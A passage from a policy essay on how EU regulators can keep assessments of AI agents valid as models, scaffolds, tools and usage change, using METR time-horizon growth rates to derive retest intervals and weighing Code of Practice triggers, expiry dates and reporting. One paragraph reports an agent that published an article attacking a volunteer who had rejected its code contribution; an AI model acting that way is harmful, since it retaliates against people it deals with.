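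EU law gives regulators reasons both to act early and to hold back. Gasiola and colleagues explain that the precautionary principle can justify preventive measures when the science is uncertain, but that these measures must still rest on a risk assessment. The Code applies the principle particularly to systemic risks that can't yet be fully assessed with the available data. The principle of proportionality also requires a regulator to consider the burden on providers, deployers and public authorities. In Gasiola and colleagues' reading, the Act leaves minimal-risk systems unregulated because the burden of regulating them would outweigh the benefit.

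Critics of precaution can object that blocking a model carries risks too. A model that can find security flaws helps criminals, but it also helps the people who repair those flaws. The Code similarly encourages providers to reduce biological dangers without unduly weakening a model's use in medicine. Companies also come to depend on a model, and Cornelißen notes that American restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed how quickly one can become unavailable in the EU. The Commission warned at the time that the restrictions shouldn't be discriminatory, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

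These objections apply most to long bans based on little evidence, and less to a short suspension, which the regulator can lift within days if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. The case for precaution is strongest when nobody can reverse the decision. If A publishes its model's weights, people can copy them, and nobody can recall every copy. A should therefore need much stronger evidence to publish the weights than to offer the same model through an API, where it can still cut off access.

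## Keeping an assessment valid as agents change

Suppose the AI Office finishes assessing the purchasing agent in March. By June, A has released a new model, B has rewritten its software, C has raised the payment limit, and B has 400 more customers. Each change makes a different part of the assessment out of date, so the office may have to redo only some of it.

### Four kinds of change

| Change | Dated example | What the regulator has to redo |
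|---|---|---|
| New model | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Capability and conduct tests |
| Better scaffold, or more computing for the same model | GPT-4o and o3 in two sets of test software, January 2026 | Capability tests, with the new scaffold or budget |
| New tools and permissions | An agent that published an attack on a volunteer, February 2026 | The risk model, and conduct tests with the new tool |
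| Wider use | A vending agent in a newspaper's offices, December 2025 | Estimates of frequency and total harm |

Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Its estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, up from five for Opus 4.5. A provider knows about a change like this before anyone else.

Scaffold changes are harder to see from outside. When METR moved its tests to different software in January 2026, it ran five models on the same tasks in the old and new software. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly worse in the new software, and GPT-4o's time horizon was 6 minutes instead of 9. A regulator that had tested GPT-4o only in the new software could have underestimated its time horizon by a third. On METR's newer set of tasks, the old and new software gave almost the same horizons, so the effect depends on the tasks.

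The volunteer in the third example had rejected an agent's contribution to a software project. The agent, which used the OpenClaw software, then wrote and published an article attacking the volunteer, according to Gardhouse and Oueslati. A test of the same model's programming could not have led to such an article being published if the model had no way to publish anything.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe a vending agent that did well in Anthropic's offices but lost money at the *Wall Street Journal*, where the system was the same but the customers were different. Having more customers also increases the expected harm, even when the new customers resemble the old ones. If B went from 800 customers to 1,600, the event tree's estimate would rise from two irreversible harms a year to four, although every test result would still be correct.

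### How fast the time horizon grows

The speed of change is easiest to estimate for capabilities. In its January 2026 update, METR calculated that the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, had doubled every 131 days since 2023 (uncertainty range 107 to 161 days). The doubling time is 89 days for models released since 2024 and 196 days for the whole period since 2019.

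This range doesn't fully include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. With its older tasks, METR had estimated a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis hardly changed the doubling time, but he describes a possible bias that he couldn't test. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the human times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

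### Whether growth is speeding up

The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that capabilities there improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. She works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR wouldn't be surprised by any factor from 1.3 to 3, and guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration.

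Cotra estimates how much faster researchers must be working. Progress comes from more computing power and better methods. If better methods alone explain the doubling, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must be working four to nine times as fast. Because good ideas also get harder to find, Cotra estimates that they now work about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

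Cotra argues that better AI models will speed up research further, which will produce better models sooner. But the same model of AI progress implies that AI has to help more and more just to maintain the current pace, so the acceleration could also level off.

Others doubt that the recent pace will last, or that it means much outside tests. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing, because companies can raise that share quickly only while it is small. Naam finds that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph of Anthropic's progress and reads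 it as a single large jump with the Mythos models, followed by a moderate acceleration.

Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence. METR, which saw the evidence, writes that much of it has several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's index also doesn't measure time horizons, so one can't simply halve METR's doubling time. A regulator could plan for a doubling time of about four months and check whether its decisions would still hold if the doubling time were three months.

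### From a growth rate to a retest interval

If the horizon doubles every d months, an assessment that takes T months describes agents that are weaker than the newest ones by a factor of

2^(T/d).

For T = 6 and d = 4, the factor is 2.8. If the level that worries the regulator is k times above the measured one, agents reach it after

d × log₂(k)

months. For k = 8 and d = 4, that is 12 months, because eight is three doublings. The estimates from METR's update give quite different answers.

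| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Time to grow eightfold |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (since 2024) | 4.2 times | 9 months |
| 107 days (low end since 2023) | 3.3 times | 11 months |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 2.6 times | 13 months |
| 161 days (high end since 2023) | 2.2 times | 16 months |
| 196 days (since 2019) | 1.9 times | 19 months |

The regulator can't wait the full 12 months before it tests again. The next test takes time, and so do any safeguards that it shows to be necessary. The first measurement may also have been too low. If e is the factor by which it could be too low, and S the number of months needed for safeguards, the regulator has to start the next test within

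d × log₂(k/e) − T − S

months of the last one. Suppose d is 4, k is 8 and e is 2, the test takes two months and safeguards take three. The interval is then 4 × 2 − 2 − 3 = 3 months. An e of 2 is not especially cautious, because ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3.

With a doubling time of 89 days, the interval shrinks to less than four weeks. If the test takes six months instead of two, the formula gives minus one month even at the slower pace, so no schedule works and the regulator would have to ask for safeguards before it had the results.

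The calculation also assumes that the danger rises in step with the horizon, which the results from Fithian make doubtful. The interval is best used to plan tests, not to forecast when something bad will happen.

The formula doesn't protect against a sudden jump. It treats growth as smooth, but capabilities rise in steps as companies release models. At a doubling time of four months, the horizon should have grown from 5 hours to about 7.7 between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It reached about 12, which is two and a half months of growth more than expected. In the example above, that would leave two weeks of the three-month interval. Part of this jump may be noise, because the range for Opus 4.6 was so wide. But a fourfold jump would use up the whole margin on the day of release, even if the last test had ended a week earlier, so only a test tied to the release itself would help.

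### Deadlines and triggers in the Code

The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires a provider to send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model hasn't changed or if a more capable one will come out within a month. The provider must also update the report whenever it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples of such reasons include new tools, more computing power when the model runs, a change in how companies use it, and a serious incident or near miss. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full assessment before customers get the changed model.

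This formally covers all four kinds of change, but its effect depends on what A knows. A can see its own new model, but it may not hear about B's new scaffold and can't see C's payment limit. A also judges whether a change is "material". A six-month deadline is long when horizons can more than double in that time.

Providers can choose triggers that adapt to the pace of progress. As of 2025, Anthropic ran its full tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of fine-tuning, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). Effective compute accounts for better methods as well as more computing power. If progress doubles in speed, a trigger based on effective compute leads to tests twice as often, while a fixed schedule does not adjust. Neither part of Anthropic's rule would respond to anything B or C does.

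Providers can also loosen their own triggers. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some commitments had become weaker or vaguer in later versions without a clear reason. A provider that raised its trigger from four times to eight would wait for three doublings instead of two, and so test a third less often. The AI Office should look for such changes in the changelogs it receives.

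Keeping an assessment valid mostly takes skilled people's time. When the Code was a draft, companies objected that frequent reports would make safety engineers spend their time on redundant paperwork. That objection is fair for reports that repeat the last one, which is presumably why the Code exempts unchanged models.

### Quick tests on every release

A standing test suite, a fixed set of tasks that a provider or regulator runs on each new version of an agent, can give results quickly. METR estimates that the roughly 1,000 runs in one of its full evaluations should take about a day, although repairs and checks make the whole process take much longer. A first result within a day or two seems realistic if the set is smaller and the test environment already works.

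A quick suite gives less precise results. Suppose it has 100 tasks, all of a length at which the old model succeeds half the time. Two equally good models could easily score 14 percentage points apart by chance, so a new model would have to score about 64% before the regulator could be confident that it was better. On a success curve like the one in the ten-attempt example (b = 1), a score of 64% means a horizon 1.8 times as long, or more than three months of growth. A quick suite can therefore detect large jumps, but it is poor at tracking gradual progress.

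The test would miss a better scaffold unless B also ran the test each time it updated its software. It would not measure C's permissions or how many customers B has. Someone also has to keep replacing the tasks as they leak or become too easy.

### Forecasts with a safety margin

The Code also calls for providers to estimate when they will have a model that reaches a higher risk tier. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) combines such estimates with safety margins and with trigger points for light and full evaluations. A forecast takes little work and can give the AI Office months to prepare.

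Forecasts by well-informed people can still be too low. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed roughly 40 hours. By early March she considered this forecast much too conservative. The figure for GPT-6 Astra in November was about a working week, close to the top of her range.

A wider margin protects against such errors but can require safeguards earlier than necessary. To stay valid for six months at the fastest rate in the table, a finding needs a margin of 4.2. If horizons double only every 131 days, that margin would require A to add safeguards almost nine months before its models reached the dangerous level. Nine months of unnecessary restrictions may be acceptable for an ability that could help criminals break into hospitals, but probably not for one that mainly makes the purchasing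 agent better at its job.

A forecast of A's capabilities also doesn't cover what B and C will do with them.

### Expiry dates

The AI Office could give each finding an end date and a list of conditions. For instance, it could find that an agent on A's current model can't break into a defended network, with the finding valid until 30 September or until A increases the model's computing budget, whichever comes first. Without an end date, companies could keep quoting the finding for years.

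An expiry date would have limited legal force. A doesn't need a licence to sell its model in the EU, so the model would stay on the market after the finding lapsed, but neither A nor the office could rely on the old result any more. By contrast, the Act sets a minimum wait before some reassessments. A provider whose model the Commission has designated as carrying systemic risk can ask for a reassessment only after six months.

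Short expiry dates create a lot of work. If the office covered ten models and each finding lasted three months, its 36 evaluation staff would have 40 renewals a year. The office could reduce this work by setting later dates for models further below the dangerous level. Under the formula above, a model 32 times below that level would need a new test after 11 months instead of three. An expiry date alone also misses any change that happens before it, so the conditions matter more than the date.

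### Continuous reporting

Data from B would be more useful than another test of A's model for tracking changes in an agent's tools, permissions and scale of use. If B regularly reported its customer numbers, tools and payment limits to a register, the AI Office or a national authority could notice when an agent had gone beyond what its assessment covered.

Gardhouse and Oueslati criticise the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment for being periodic, since how an agent makes decisions can change as people use it. Faroldi wants the Code to require internal audits of whether an agent's goals drift after release. Such drift wouldn't appear in B's totals.

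Reporting requires some engineering time from B and a lot of reading by the regulator, and usage data raises privacy problems. The main weakness of reporting is that it misses abilities nobody has used yet. A new model could be capable of breaking into networks for weeks before anyone tried, and all of B's figures would look normal.

### Rules that the Commission can amend

The Commission can change some of the Act's technical rules by delegated act, without a new law. It can amend the computing threshold for systemic risk, add benchmarks and indicators, and update the criteria in Annex XIII. For example, it could add the time horizon to the criteria for designating a model.

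Delegated acts are quicker than legislation but slow compared with the pace at which agents change. After the Commission adopts one, the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of 1.7 in three months and 2.8 in six, not counting the months of drafting.

They also deal with only part of the problem. A delegated act can bring more models under the strictest rules, for instance when better training methods make the old computing threshold too high. But it can't add a new duty to Article 55, and it does nothing about a payment limit that C raised last week.

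The Code has a separate review process. A statement published the same day as the Code, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, recommends regular reviews, for instance every two years, so that providers can plan. With a doubling every four months, two years brings six doublings, or a factor of 64. Reviews every two years only work if the Code sets the duties and leaves the choice of tests to documents that can change much faster.

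### How long before an ability is freely available

All of these remedies work only if some company can still restrict the model. That is no longer true once people can download a model with the same ability, because they can run it on their own computers and remove its safeguards.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were about three months behind the best closed models on average. If the AI Office starts testing A's model on the day of its release and takes two months, it has about one month left in which restricting the model would keep the ability from most criminals. If open-weight models take six months to catch up on a particular ability, the Office has four months left. It gains more time if A lets it start testing before release.

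These are rough figures. An average lag on benchmarks may not apply to a specific skill such as writing malware, and a large model is expensive to run even if downloading it is free. But the estimate suggests that restrictions on A mainly gain time, and that the regulator should decide early how to use it. Software makers could repair the flaws the new model can find. B could make its agent confirm every new bank account by phone, which works against a forged invoice whichever model wrote it.

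The Code exempts a provider from the duty to secure its model against theft if a freely downloadable model is more capable, and the template from METR (2025) contains a similar limit. The exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little. Extending it to monitoring would be a mistake, because A's customers can still cause harm with A's model.

### Medicines and medical software

Drug regulators have long dealt with risks that appear only after approval. Under the EU's 2001 medicines directive, companies file safety reports every six months for the first two years after launch, every year for the next two, and every three years after that. A first authorisation lasts five years, and after one renewal it normally has no end date.

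This schedule suits a product that stays the same. The painkiller Vioxx came onto the American market in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks. Patients in 2004 were taking the same substance as in 1999, so evidence accumulated over those five years. But evidence about an agent loses value as the agent changes, so a regulator that copied the medicines schedule would check less and less often as its knowledge became more outdated. Regulators would do better to copy the duty to keep looking for harm after launch and to report suspected cases before anyone has proved the cause.

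Medical software is a closer comparison. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI-based devices submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes the changes the maker intends to make, how it will test each one, and what effects it expects. Once the agency authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

B could write such a plan for new tools, for example to add price-comparison sites that the agent can only read, test each with 300 orders, and remove any that leads to a wrong payment. The approach works much less well for new models, because B doesn't control A's next model and even A can't list in advance everything the model will be able to do. A medical device, by contrast, has a narrow purpose, and its maker controls the changes.

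### The objection from legal certainty

Companies can reasonably object that they can't plan if the requirements keep changing. If B spends a year preparing for one set of tests and the AI Office then replaces them, the money is wasted, and a large competitor can absorb that loss more easily than B can. It would also be unfair to fine A for failing a test that didn't exist when A released its model.

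The usual reply is that the duty to assess risks can stay fixed while the tests change. Article 55 of the EU AI Act already takes this approach, requiring providers to evaluate their models with protocols and tools that reflect "the state of the art" without naming any particular test. A provider knows that it has to assess and reduce systemic risks this year and next, even if the best way to measure them changes.

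That reply is right about the duty, but it overlooks that a new test can change whether the same agent passes. When METR changed its tasks and software in January 2026, GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model was the same. If the law had required extra safeguards above 180 minutes, OpenAI would have had to add them because of METR's update.

The AI Office could avoid most of this by running the old and new tests side by side for a few months and publishing how the scores compare. It could also announce changes in advance and promise not to fine a provider for relying in good faith on the tests in force at the time. It shouldn't promise that a model which passed the old test can stay on the market unchanged. If a better test shows that A's model can break into hospitals' computer systems, A needs time to respond, but the hospitals are already at risk.
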